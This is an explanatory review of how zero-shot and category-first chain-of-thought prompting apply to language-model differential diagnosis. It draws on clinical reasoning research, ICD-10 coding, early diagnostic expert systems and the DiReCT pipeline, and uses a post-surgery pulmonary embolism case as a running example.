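# Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting for clinical diagnosis: reasoning from broad categories to specific diagnoses

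## Differential diagnosis, language models and step-by-step prompts

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting instructs a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, without giving it any solved examples. In clinical diagnosis, the instruction can be as short as "Let's think step by step", placed after a description of a patient. It can also specify the steps. A category-first prompt asks the model to name the broad classes of disease that fit, called parent categories, such as infection or cardiovascular disease, and then to list specific diagnoses within each. Clinicians learn to reason in a similar way. Researchers have often tested step-by-step prompting on medical problems but have rarely tested the category-first version, so results for the general technique may not hold for it.

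### What a differential diagnosis is for

A differential diagnosis is a list of the diseases that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood. Clinicians need this list because most symptoms have several possible causes. Breathlessness, for example, can come from asthma, pneumonia, heart failure, anaemia or panic. The clinician takes a history, examines the patient and lists the candidate diseases. The ranking also takes into account how dangerous each disease would be to miss. Test results then narrow the list. Sometimes more than one disease remains possible, and the clinician treats the best guess.

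A hypothetical 62-year-old patient has sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain a week after a knee replacement. The diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries, though pneumonia, a collapsed lung, a heart attack or a strained muscle between the ribs would also fit the symptoms. *ICD-Code I26.9*, a page of the German health ministry's patient portal, explains that such clots can form elsewhere in the body. They most often start in the veins of the leg or pelvis, then break loose and travel to the lungs. The knee replacement is a clue because leg surgery followed by days of little movement makes a clot in the leg more likely.

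The two ways of getting this list wrong have very different prices. Adding pulmonary embolism when the patient has a strained muscle costs a blood test, perhaps a scan, some hours and some worry. Leaving it off when the patient has a clot can cost a life: Medentic's *I26-I28*, a software vendor's guide to the diagnostic codes, warns of sudden death where nobody identifies and treats the embolism promptly. A rough piece of arithmetic captures the imbalance. If *p* is the chance that the patient has the disease, *L* the harm of missing it and *C* the cost of checking, then checking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. Suppose a missed embolism is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. Then any chance above 1 in 200 justifies the scan, even though embolism is "unlikely" at that level in every ordinary sense of the word. (The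 200 is made up, and the sum assumes that the scan finds the clot and that treatment works. Few clinicians calculate like this at the bedside.)

Adding diseases to the list still has a downside. A list of forty would lead to a great many tests, some of which would find abnormalities that were never going to do harm. A clinician wants a list long enough to include the dangerous candidates and ordered well enough to act on. A language model that ranks embolism third of five may therefore be more useful for this patient than one that offers a single confident "pneumonia", but an evaluation that scores only the first answer will not show the difference.

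### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that estimates which text is likely to follow which. It works in tokens, which are word pieces. A short common word is often one token, while "embolism" might take two or three. In training, the model learns to predict the next token in a sequence, as *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025), a paper on checking blockchain programs, puts it in its background section. To produce an answer, the model repeats that prediction. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token it knows, picks one, adds it to the end, and begins again with the slightly longer text. For a text of *n* tokens this amounts to

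P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". If the program always picks the most probable token, a procedure called greedy decoding, the same prompt should give the same answer each time. If it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the same patient can get a different list on a second run.

For diagnosis, the most important part of the formula is the text to the right of the bar, which includes the description of the patient and whatever the model has written so far. Once the model has written "this looks like an infection", those words influence every token that follows, and would probably make "pneumonia" a more likely continuation and "embolism" a less likely one. The model can write a correction later, but the basic procedure doesn't let it delete earlier text.

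### From worked examples to a bare instruction

A prompt is the text a person gives a model to steer its answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for disease diagnosis*, a review of research up to 2024, list four usual components: an instruction, context, input data and a description of the desired output. For the knee patient, these might be a request for likely diagnoses, the emergency department setting, the symptoms and history, and a note asking for five diseases with the most likely first. A zero-shot prompt has no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt includes a few, such as three other patients with their correct diagnoses. Zhou and colleagues counted 278 diagnostic studies that relied on prompting, of which most (194) used zero-shot prompts, 35 used few-shot prompts and 37 used chain-of-thought.

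Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. It was introduced as a few-shot technique, in which the prompt includes solved examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight school-level maths problems with the working spelled out and put them before each new problem. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The example works out that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds 5 and 6 to get 11, whereas an ordinary example would give only the answer. On GSM8K, a collection of such word problems, Google's PaLM model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 17.9% when the examples had only answers and 56.9% when they included working. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with the working than without it.

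The same researchers also tested whether the content and position of the written steps mattered, which bears more directly on diagnosis than the headline figure. They used LaMDA, another Google model, which solved 6.5% of the GSM8K problems with answer-only examples and 14.3% with worked ones. It solved 6.4% when they replaced the working with a row of dots, which gives the model extra tokens but no content, and 6.1% when they moved the working after the answer. The steps therefore helped only when they had content and came before the answer. The second result is expected, since a model writes in order and words that follow an answer cannot influence it. However, these are low scores from one model on arithmetic, and they leave open how much the kind of step matters.

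Later in 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. Their method, zero-shot chain-of-thought, has two stages. The first prompt gives the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model writes its reasoning. The second prompt contains the question, that reasoning, and the beginning of a closing sentence such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples raised the same model's accuracy to 48.7%, so the five-word instruction gave about four fifths of that improvement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the instruction alone helps on many benchmarks, though often less than a prompt written by hand for the task. The method is attractive in medicine because nobody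 has to write worked examples for every kind of patient.

The instruction did not help on every task. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, Kojima and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, even though much of the written reasoning looked sensible. Diagnosis resembles both the commonsense and the maths tasks, because it requires knowing many facts about diseases and combining several findings. The maths results are therefore a poor guide to how the instruction affects a patient's differential, which has to be tested separately on medical questions. The 2022 figures are also dated, because they describe models that tended to answer straight away unless prompted to reason first.

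### Models that reason without being asked

A reasoning model is one trained to reason at length before answering, without being prompted to. OpenAI's o1 models made the idea widely known in September 2024. On the day of their release, Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described them as models trained for chain-of-thought. As of late 2026, the leading models normally work this way. OpenAI tells developers that its reasoning models use internal reasoning tokens before they respond, and that reasoning cannot be turned off in its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. Reasoning also cannot be turned off in Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*. Nearly all the models in Google's *Gemini thinking* have reasoning on by default, at a level the user can raise or lower. Much of this reasoning is hidden from users, and Anthropic returns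 at most a summary of it.

It is unclear what "Let's think step by step" adds to such a model. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) raises the possibility that outside instructions about how to reason conflict with the pattern the model already follows. The value of step-by-step reasoning is also difficult to measure, because the comparison requires answers produced without it, and those have become hard to get.

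Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much a step-by-step instruction improved on "direct" answers obtained in two ways. In the first, they asked the model for only its final answer. In the second, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for working. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with its reasoning mode switched off, the improvement on competition maths problems was 2.7 percentage points by the first method and 16.0 by the second. The gap arose mostly because the model went past 16 tokens on 79% of the questions when asked for only the answer. Even when told not to show any working under any circumstances, 29 smaller models with downloadable weights answered at length about a third of the time.

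Those experiments used mathematics, logic and general-knowledge questions, not clinical cases, but the same difficulty applies to medical studies. If a study compares a plain question with "think step by step" on a recent model and finds no difference, the model may have reasoned both times. The result is then weak evidence about whether reasoning helps, but it shows that the instruction was not needed, which is more practical for someone writing prompts to know.

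### Scoring a list of diagnoses

Top-*k* accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among a model's first *k* suggestions. If the correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism and the model lists it third, the case counts as a miss for top-1 accuracy and a hit for top-5. The F1 score suits patients who have several diagnoses at once. It is the harmonic mean of precision *P* (the share of the model's diagnoses that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of the correct diagnoses that the model found), or 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If a record has four correct diagnoses and a model gives five, three of them right, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67.

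Both measures need a rule for deciding when two names mean the same disease, and whether a wrong diagnosis is close to the right one. Many researchers take the rule from ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's international classification of diseases. ICD-10 is a tree with four main levels: chapters, sections, categories and subcategories. *Influenza and pneumonia*, from the NHS's online copy of the classification, shows the upper part of one branch, and the German portal's *ICD-Code J11* and *ICD-Code J11.0* show the lower part. The branch for the knee patient is in the NHS's *Diseases of the circulatory system*.

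| Level | Influenza | Pulmonary embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter | Diseases of the respiratory system (J00–J99) | Diseases of the circulatory system (I00–I99) |
| Section | Influenza and pneumonia (J09–J18) | Pulmonary heart disease and diseases of pulmonary circulation (I26–I28) |
| Category | Influenza, virus not identified (J11) | Pulmonary embolism (I26) |
| Subcategory | Influenza with pneumonia, virus not identified (J11.0) | Pulmonary embolism without mention of acute cor pulmonale (I26.9) |

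Acute cor pulmonale is sudden strain on the right side of the heart, and a pulmonary embolism with it has its own code, I26.0. In ICD-10, a "category" is a narrow group with a three-character code, such as J11 or I26. The parent category in a category-first prompt is much broader, closer to an ICD-10 chapter.

The knee patient's case in the right-hand column is easy to misclassify. ICD-10 lists pulmonary embolism as a disease of the circulation, in a different chapter from pneumonia and influenza. A person or a model may naturally think of "respiratory disease" first, because the patient is short of breath, the pain is in the chest and the clot is in the lung.

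## How clinicians move from broad categories to specific diagnoses

A doctor who sees the knee patient may think of pulmonary embolism immediately, without first asking whether the problem lies in the lungs or the circulation. Since the 1970s, psychologists and medical educators have tried to explain how doctors reach such diagnoses. They have proposed that doctors test early guesses, recognise familiar patterns, or work down the branches of a mental scheme. Only the last method moves from broad categories to specific diseases, as a category-first prompt does.

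### Guesses, patterns and schemes

In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched doctors and students interview standardised patients, people trained to present a case. Participants at Michigan State thought aloud, while those at McMaster watched a video of the interview afterwards and described what they had been thinking. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka published the Michigan State work in 1978 as a book, *Medical Problem Solving*. According to *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005), a review of three decades of such studies, both groups found that participants thought of several possible diagnoses within a few minutes, then gathered information for or against each. This is usually called hypothetico-deductive reasoning. With the knee patient, a doctor might think of embolism, pneumonia and a heart attack almost at once, then ask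 about fever, check the calf for swelling and order a heart tracing.

Students used much the same method, however, so it could not explain why experts were better. Experts produced better hypotheses, but not more of them, and no sooner. The accuracy of the early hypotheses strongly predicted the final diagnosis. Success on one case also only weakly predicted success on the next, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Norman concludes that diagnostic skill depends on extensive knowledge, much of it specific to the problem, and not on a general method of reasoning.

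Memory of past patients is one source of good early guesses, but it can also mislead. Norman describes an experiment in which trainee doctors learned to read heart tracings. Half saw a heart attack in a 55-year-old banker, and the other half saw it in an 80-year-old woman. Later, all of them read a tracing from a 55-year-old banker whose real problem was a left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring. Trainees who had seen the earlier banker were right 23% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A patient's job has no bearing on which diagnosis is right, so the trainees were probably matching the new case to the old one without realising it. The researchers had chosen tracings that could plausibly fit either diagnosis, and the effect might have been smaller with clear-cut ones.

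A scheme is a more deliberate method that starts from a complaint, such as fatigue, and divides the possible causes into branches that end in specific diagnoses. A scheme for breathlessness might first divide cases by whether it came on suddenly. For sudden cases, the next division might be by chest X-ray, where a clear film would point towards embolism or asthma and away from pneumonia or a collapsed lung. In 1997 Mandin and three co-authors argued that medical schools should teach schemes instead of the hypothetico-deductive method, because a scheme both organises a student's knowledge and directs the search through it. The University of Calgary had already built a whole medical curriculum around clinical presentations, 126 by Norman's count.

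### Whether the strategy makes the difference

The best-known comparison of the three strategies, *Diagnostic reasoning strategies and diagnostic success* (Coderre, Mandin and colleagues, 2003), also comes from Calgary. Experts and non-experts thought aloud while they diagnosed cases covering four kinds of digestive complaint. The researchers identified the strategy behind each attempt and used logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to relate it to whether the diagnosis was right. According to the figures Norman gives, the odds of success were about 5 times as high with a scheme, and about 10 times as high with pattern recognition, as with hypothetico-deductive reasoning. These ratios can make the difference in success rates look larger than it is. If hypothetico-deductive reasoning had worked half the time (an invented baseline), five times the odds would mean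 a success rate of 83%, and ten times would mean 91%.

Nobody assigned the strategies, so the study cannot show that they caused the success. Suppose a specialist recognises coeliac disease immediately but has never seen the rarer condition in the next case. The coeliac case counts as a success for pattern recognition. In the rare case, the specialist lists possibilities, tests them one by one and gets the diagnosis wrong. Pattern recognition then looks far superior, even if changing the method would have altered neither answer. The analysis did find separate effects for expertise and type of complaint, but the low correlations between cases suggest that "expert" is a crude measure of whether someone knew the disease in question. Coderre and colleagues argued that reverse causation was unlikely, but Norman thinks an observational study cannot rule it out.

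Experiments in which researchers assign the strategy are more informative, and their results are less dramatic. In one that Norman reviews, medical students learned to diagnose skin conditions and were then told either to go with the overall pattern or to identify the features carefully first. Both instructions led to the same accuracy. In a later version, a group that started with the pattern and then checked it systematically did about 10% better.

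Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013), in *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, tested schemes directly. Nine kidney specialists and six trainees in the specialty each worked through ten written cases. For each case, they gave an initial diagnosis from a few opening facts, then either listed the alternatives or drew a scheme. They then read the rest of the case, weighed it for and against each alternative or analysed it with the scheme, and gave a final diagnosis. Each participant used each method on five cases, in random order. Among the trainees, the odds of a correct final diagnosis were 5.7 times as high with the scheme as with the list (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 20.3). The interval is very wide, as expected with only 30 trainee diagnoses by each method. Among the specialists there was no clear difference, though the estimate was slightly worse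 for schemes.

The specialists also produced no scheme in 70% of the cases where they were instructed to, compared with 3% for trainees. The trial is therefore a poor test of how schemes affect experts. The results for trainees are encouraging, but kidney medicine has unusually well-defined rules, so the same instruction might help less in a field such as psychiatry.

### Checklists by cause and by organ

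A checklist of categories is simpler than a scheme because it has no forks. The doctor tries to think of a disease in each category. Spinner's *VINDICATE Mnemonic* recommends one such checklist, VINDICATE, to medical students on the wards. It sorts diseases by cause. For breathlessness, it might produce the following list.

| Letter | Type of cause | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| V | Vascular | Pulmonary embolism |
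| I | Infectious | Pneumonia |
| N | Neoplastic (tumours) | Lung cancer |
| D | Degenerative | Emphysema |
| I | Iatrogenic (due to treatment) or intoxication | Too much intravenous fluid after surgery |
| C | Congenital | A heart defect present from birth |
| A | Autoimmune | Lung scarring in rheumatoid arthritis |
| T | Traumatic | A collapsed lung after a broken rib |
| E | Endocrine or metabolic | Acid build-up in uncontrolled diabetes |

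Sorting by organ gives a different list. The doctor might start with the airways (asthma, an inhaled peanut), then move on to the lung tissue (pneumonia), the lining around the lungs (a collapsed lung) and the lung's arteries (embolism). The doctor might then consider the heart (heart failure, a heart attack), the blood (anaemia), the breathing muscles and their nerves, and finally the mind (panic). Sorting this way makes it easy to think of asthma, anaemia and panic, none of which has an obvious letter in VINDICATE, but it is less likely to remind the doctor of the intravenous fluid.

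Pulmonary embolism appears on both lists, though its category is debatable. It is a vascular problem, but this patient's clot followed an operation, so "iatrogenic" would also be defensible. The ambiguity does no harm here because a doctor who considers every category needs to think of embolism in only one of them.

Ho, Coloma and colleagues (2025), in *IMPASSIVE DICTATING*, proposed a longer checklist with 18 categories. It adds psychiatric, social, structural, allergic, genetic and idiopathic (unexplained) causes, among others, so panic and asthma now have a category. They checked it against two lists of diseases and causes of death, with 371 and 115 entries, and found at least one category for every entry. This is evidence of coverage, but it does not show that doctors find more diagnoses with the checklist than without it. Ho and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which medical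 students compared four aids to building a differential, including a mental scan through the body, and rated the one based on disease mechanisms least effective. Ho and colleagues accept that 18 letters may be too many for a busy clinic and suggest using their mnemonic for teaching and for unusual or complicated patients.

### Programs that worked down a tree of diseases

Early diagnostic programs turned the descent from category to disease into an explicit procedure. MDX, which researchers at Ohio State University built in the late 1970s and early 1980s, is the clearest example. Chandrasekaran, Mittal and Smith, in *MDX AND RELATED MEDICAL DECISION-MAKING SYSTEMS*, describe its subject as cholestasis, a syndrome in which bile does not flow properly from the liver. The program consisted of small modules arranged in a tree, with one module for each category or disease. Its method had the name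 "establish-refine". For a patient with a gallstone blocking the bile duct, it would work roughly like this:

1. The module at the top checks whether the patient is ill at all, then passes the case to the modules below it, including those for the heart and the liver.
2. The heart module finds too little evidence and rejects the case. MDX then skips every heart disease in the tree without examining any of them.
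3. The liver module finds enough evidence and passes the case down to cholestasis, cirrhosis and hepatitis. Cholestasis accepts it.
4. The next level separates causes inside the liver from causes outside it. Below "outside" is the module for stones.

Each module scored its evidence from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definite"), and a score of 2 or 3 counted as established. *CSRL* (Bylander, Mittal and Chandrasekaran, 1983), a paper on a programming language for such systems, gives the rules for the part of the stone module that covered physical signs. Cramping abdominal pain with an infection of the bile ducts scored 3. The same pain with vomiting scored 2, and the pain or the infection alone scored 1. Anything else scored −1. The module then combined this result with scores for the X-ray and the patient's history.

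The method was attractive because it saved computation. Chandrasekaran points out in *Towards a Taxonomy Of Problem Solving Types* that rejecting a category also rules out everything beneath it, so large parts of the program never have to run. But wrongly rejecting a category near the top removes the right answer, and doubt about where a disease belongs in the tree is no longer harmless.

*Control Issues in Classificatory Diagnosis* (Sticklen, Chandrasekaran and Josephson, 1985) described two problems with the procedure. Modules often had too little information to either accept or reject a case, and there were too many such modules to follow up everything below them. Some broad categories also had no evidence of their own, so the only way to establish them was to look for the specific diseases underneath, which reverses the intended order.

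Patients with two diseases complicate a top-down search. Sticklen and colleagues imagine a patient with cholestasis and cardiac cirrhosis, which is liver damage due to heart disease. The patient's bilirubin, a substance that the liver clears from the blood, is at 9 mg/dl. Cardiac cirrhosis can explain only about 3 of that, so its module scores the disease at just +1, while cholestasis gets +2. A strict top-down search would stop there, with cholestasis established and cardiac cirrhosis in doubt. In the proposed repair, the liver module above them detects that the two contributions could add up. It sends each disease back for a second assessment, with a bilirubin of 3 for cardiac cirrhosis and 6 for cholestasis, and now both score +2. Cardiac cirrhosis also sits under "liver" but depends on a problem filed under "heart", so its module needs information from a different branch of the tree.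 Sticklen and colleagues could add these features, but the search was then no longer a simple descent from broad categories to specific diseases.

NEOMYCIN, a program from Stanford University, grew out of a criticism of its predecessor, MYCIN, which gave advice on certain infections. MYCIN in effect worked downwards, from infection to meningitis to bacterial meningitis to the specific bacterium. Clancey and Letsinger (1981), in *NEOMYCIN*, observed that this worked only because the doctor using the program had already thought of meningitis. Nobody can start from "disease" and consider every possibility in turn. The first symptoms usually bring a doctor to somewhere in the middle of the tree of diseases. The doctor then moves up the tree to check that the broad category is right, and back down to find the specific cause.

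The demonstration case was a four-year-old boy with double vision. That symptom directly triggered two hypotheses, meningitis and a mass in the brain. The boy also had a headache, so the program asked about a stiff neck, which he had. It only then moved up a level to check whether this was an infection at all, by asking about fever, which he also had. Next it compared chronic meningitis with a brain abscess. Both are lasting infections of the nervous system, but an abscess affects one spot, so the program asked about signs confined to one part of the nervous system and found none. Finally, it worked down through the causes of chronic meningitis and found that the boy had a risk factor for tuberculosis and also had leukaemia, which makes some fungal infections more likely.

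This version had only one or two rules for most hypotheses, and it could not have diagnosed a brain tumour or a bleed because it had no way to confirm either. It also did not account for urgency or cost, which would both matter a good deal to a doctor seeing this boy.

### Reasoning or recognition

Clancey and Letsinger intended NEOMYCIN to model how doctors think as well as to produce answers. Clancey (1985) explains in *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating A Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy* that it modelled a single physician and that its design drew on that physician's own explanations. Relying on these explanations is a weakness if experts mostly recognise the answer and then construct reasoning to justify it.

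There is some evidence that clinicians' explanations can differ from how they reached a diagnosis. The trainees who misread the banker's tracing would presumably have given medical reasons for their answer, not the patient's job. Eva (2004), in a review for clinical teachers, notes that experts often use their strategies unconsciously, which limits what anyone can learn by asking them to think aloud. Patel and Groen reported in 1986 that experts reason forwards from the findings to the diagnosis, while novices start with a guess and work back. Eva, Norman and colleagues later argued that this difference might be an artefact of asking people to explain a case afterwards. A doctor who already knows the diagnosis can easily explain the case in forward order.

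Other researchers have found that experts use schemes, at least in difficult fields. Norman cites a study of kidney cases in which schemes were common and effective among both experts and novices, although the experts also used quicker methods successfully. In another study, which used very difficult kidney cases, specialists drew on far more basic science than novices did and were much more successful. The fact that specialists ignored the instruction to draw a scheme in the 2013 trial does not show whether experts use them. Bass and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may find the rules harder to recall because, unlike trainees, they no longer have to justify every diagnosis to a supervisor.

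Experts probably recognise common problems by their familiar patterns and reason explicitly about rare or confusing ones. Norman reached roughly this conclusion, but still considered it an open question how experts notice that a case doesn't fit the familiar pattern.

### Premature closure

Premature closure is settling on a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives. For example, a doctor might settle on pneumonia and prescribe antibiotics without asking about the knee operation. Bass and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that doctors misdiagnose 10–15% of patients, that faulty thinking contributes to about three quarters of diagnostic errors, and that premature closure is the most common fault.

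The ranking deserves some caution. To count a case as premature closure, a reviewer has to judge afterward that the doctor stopped too soon, usually knowing the outcome. Doctors also often stop early and get the right answer, but reviewers rarely examine those cases.

The 2013 trial offers more direct evidence. Specialists' accuracy rose from 31% for their first diagnosis to 66% for their last, and trainees' from 40% to 70%. Participants changed 35% of their diagnoses, and when a change turned a wrong diagnosis right or a right one wrong, it was an improvement 96% of the time. The trial's serious flaw is that participants also received much more information about each patient between their first and last diagnoses, and no comparison group received the information without the instructions. Some of the improvement, perhaps most of it, would have happened without the instructions. The trial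 does show that doctors can give up a first impression when they get new facts and are asked to reconsider. The specialists changed their minds about as often as the trainees, contrary to earlier claims that experienced doctors are more reluctant to do so. About a third of the final diagnoses were still wrong, even though each case contained enough information to get it right.

Checklists and schemes serve partly to prevent premature closure, because they make doctors look beyond their first idea. How well this works depends on how doctors use them. Working through all nine letters of VINDICATE makes a doctor at least consider a vascular cause. But a doctor who decides at the first branch of a scheme that the problem is an infection, and then lists six infections, has closed just as early as one who wrote down only "pneumonia". Language models can make a similar mistake.

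## A prompt that asks for categories first, and how it has been tested

A category-first prompt instructs the model to work from broad categories to specific diseases, as a clinician does. It has no standard wording, but a short version might read as follows:

> Read the patient description, then write out each of these steps in order.
>
> 1. Summarise the findings that matter for the diagnosis.
> 2. Name every broad category of disease that could explain them, including any unlikely category that contains a dangerous disease.
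> 3. List specific diagnoses under each category.
> 4. Give the findings for and against each diagnosis.
> 5. Rank the five most likely diagnoses across all categories, and mark any that a doctor should rule out urgently.

The prompt is zero-shot, and the first four steps of the reply are the chain-of-thought. The summary in step 1 brings together facts that may be far apart in a long record, such as today's breathlessness and last week's knee operation. Step 2 is the distinctive step, since steps 3 and 4 appear in many other medical prompts. Step 5 includes the words "from all the categories together" because without them a model could reasonably give the best diagnosis in each category and leave the reader to compare, for example, a strained muscle with a clot.

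For the knee patient, step 1 might produce "62 years old, sudden breathlessness, sharp chest pain, knee replacement a week ago". The table shows what steps 2 to 4 might produce. The table is an invented illustration, not the output of a model.

| Parent category | Diagnosis | For | Against, or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood vessels | Pulmonary embolism | Sudden onset, sharp pain, recent leg surgery | No examination of the calf |
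| Heart | Heart attack | Age, chest pain | Sharp pain is less typical; no heart tracing |
| Lungs and their lining | Pneumonia | Breathlessness, sharp pain | Sudden onset; no mention of fever or cough |
| Lungs and their lining | Collapsed lung | Sudden onset, sharp pain | No mention of an injury or earlier lung disease |
| Muscles and bones | Strained muscle | Sharp pain | Does not explain the breathlessness well |

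Step 5 would then put pulmonary embolism first and mark it, the heart attack and the collapsed lung as urgent. Much of the last column lists missing information. A model that treats "no mention of fever" as "no fever" may dismiss pneumonia even though nobody checked for fever.

### Choosing the categories

The person writing the prompt can let the model choose the categories or supply a fixed list. Free choice suits unusual patients, but the categories may overlap or change from one run to the next, which makes the replies hard to score. A fixed list is easier to check. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MentalSeek-Dx*, gave models 16 categories and 76 disorders from the mental health chapter of ICD-11, and a program checked the answers by exact match. However, a fixed list gives the model extra information, because it can assume that the right answer is on the list, which a doctor can't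 do. The prompts in *ASCENT* (2026) instead leave the level of detail open, requesting a suspected disorder or body system that is "neither overly specific nor overly vague".

The categories can follow organs, causes or the chapters of ICD-10. Organs and causes each bring different diseases to mind, as the two lists for breathlessness showed. ICD-10 chapters are convenient because most hospital records already carry the codes, but the chapters mix organs and causes. The chapter list in *Zero-shot Medical Event Prediction Using a Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2025) has tumours and "certain infectious and parasitic diseases" alongside diseases of the circulatory, respiratory and digestive systems. The infectious disease chapter leaves out some infections. Pneumonia, for example, is usually an infection, but its main codes are in the respiratory chapter, so a program that looked for it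 under infections would miss it.

Pulmonary embolism can be excluded in the same way. Suppose a program works through ICD-10 one level at a time. Given a patient with breathlessness and chest pain, the model outputs "lung disease". The program matches this to the respiratory chapter and then offers the model only the sections in that chapter. The model can still reach pneumonia, asthma or a collapsed lung, but not pulmonary embolism, which is in the circulatory chapter.

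The model's answer was medically reasonable, since the clot is in the lung. The error came from treating an everyday phrase as the name of an ICD chapter. If the model had written its whole answer in one reply, it could have put pulmonary embolism under "lung disease" without harm. A prompt that uses ICD chapters can reduce the risk by describing what each one contains ("circulatory system, including clots in the lung") or by keeping more than one chapter.

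### One reply or several, one category or several

A single reply takes little compute, and the model can still add diagnoses outside the categories it listed. For example, if it names only heart and lung disease in step 2, it can add panic in step 3.

The alternative is to send a separate request for each level, with a program passing the answer from one to the next. This is necessary when the options would not fit in one prompt, as with the full set of ICD codes. *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction* (2026) describes a baseline in which one specialist model picks chapters and others handle the levels below. Each model receives the clinical note and the options at its level, and is told to "select EVERY candidate the note supports". In *DermoGPT* (2026), a project on skin disease, the follow-up prompts restate the parent category and then ask for a diagnosis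 from a list. In such designs the program controls which options the model sees, so the model cannot return to a category it rejected earlier.

Keeping several categories makes that less dangerous. *KREL* (2026), a system for assigning ICD codes, does this with a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best options at each level and drops the rest. Each code gets the score

S(c) = λ S(c′) + (1 − λ) r(c)

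where c′ is the parent of code c, r(c) measures how well c itself matches the text, and λ sets how much the parent counts. (The system calculates the match from numerical representations of the texts. It does not ask a model for an opinion.)

Made-up numbers for the knee patient show the effect. Suppose λ is 0.5, the respiratory chapter scores 0.8 and the circulatory chapter scores 0.6. Pneumonia matches the case moderately well, at 0.5, and pulmonary embolism very well, at 0.9. Leaving out the level of sections between chapters and diagnoses, pneumonia scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 and pulmonary embolism scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. The program ranks embolism above pneumonia if it keeps both chapters, but never calculates a score for embolism if it keeps only the respiratory chapter, which scored higher.

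Models may need to be told to consider several categories. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* evaluates three older models, Bard, Claude 2 and GPT-4, on 104 difficult cases. On average, 2.4 to 2.7 of the diagnoses a model listed for a case shared an ICD-10 chapter with each other, but only 1.2 to 1.4 were in the same chapter as the correct diagnosis. The models often listed similar diagnoses, and these were often from the wrong category. Asking for several categories might make the guesses more varied, although it would also use up places on a short list.

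### DiReCT, an early pipeline

In *DiReCT*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) built an early pipeline that uses separate requests to move from a category to a diagnosis. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the design still shows clearly what a category step can and cannot do.

The data were 511 notes from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients in intensive care. Each note had six parts, including the main complaint, the physical examination and the test results, and averaged about 1,075 tokens. The researchers removed any text that gave away the diagnosis. Nine physicians marked the observations that supported the diagnosis and explained why, and three senior experts checked their work.

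The notes covered 25 disease categories, each with a small tree of diagnoses based on medical guidelines. Together, the trees had 65 possible final diagnoses. The tree for heart failure begins with "suspected heart failure". It moves to "strongly suspected" if a blood marker of strain on the heart is high, and to "heart failure" if an ultrasound scan is abnormal. It then splits into three types, according to how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Only this last step goes from a broad disease to a narrower one, while the earlier steps mark growing certainty that the patient has heart failure.

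The pipeline used the same model for three jobs:

1. The model read the whole note and chose one of the 25 categories.
2. It went through the six parts of the note and extracted the observations that supported this category, with a reason for each.
3. It chose among the next diagnoses down the tree, citing observations and reasons. This step repeated until the model reached a final diagnosis, or stopped because no observation supported any of the options.

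The prompts for all three jobs included "Let us think step by step", but they also told the model to output only its response. In the first job, that response was just the name of a disease. Because the models of the time had no hidden reasoning, the choice of category was in effect a direct answer. The later jobs required written reasons.

DiReCT's categories are also much narrower than the parent categories in the prompt at the start of this section. Stroke, asthma, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism are each a category, and the researchers grouped pulmonary embolism under pulmonology. The hardest step in diagnosing the knee patient, from chest pain to embolism, would fall entirely within the first job.

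Wang and colleagues tested seven models, and ran four of them with different amounts of help. The table shows the percentage of notes that each of these four got right. "List only" means the model received the 65 final diagnoses without the trees. "Criteria" are the guideline thresholds and symptoms attached to each diagnosis.

| Model | Category, trees without criteria | Final diagnosis, list only | Final diagnosis, trees without criteria | Final diagnosis, trees with criteria |
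|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.4 | 63.6 | 61.0 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.2 | 50.2 | 60.6 | 65.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.9 | 22.3 | 45.5 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.9 | 7.0 | 36.4 | 34.4 |

The other three models, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B and Zephyr 7B, were tested only with the trees and without criteria. They reached the right final diagnosis for 30.6%, 23.7% and 15.1% of notes.

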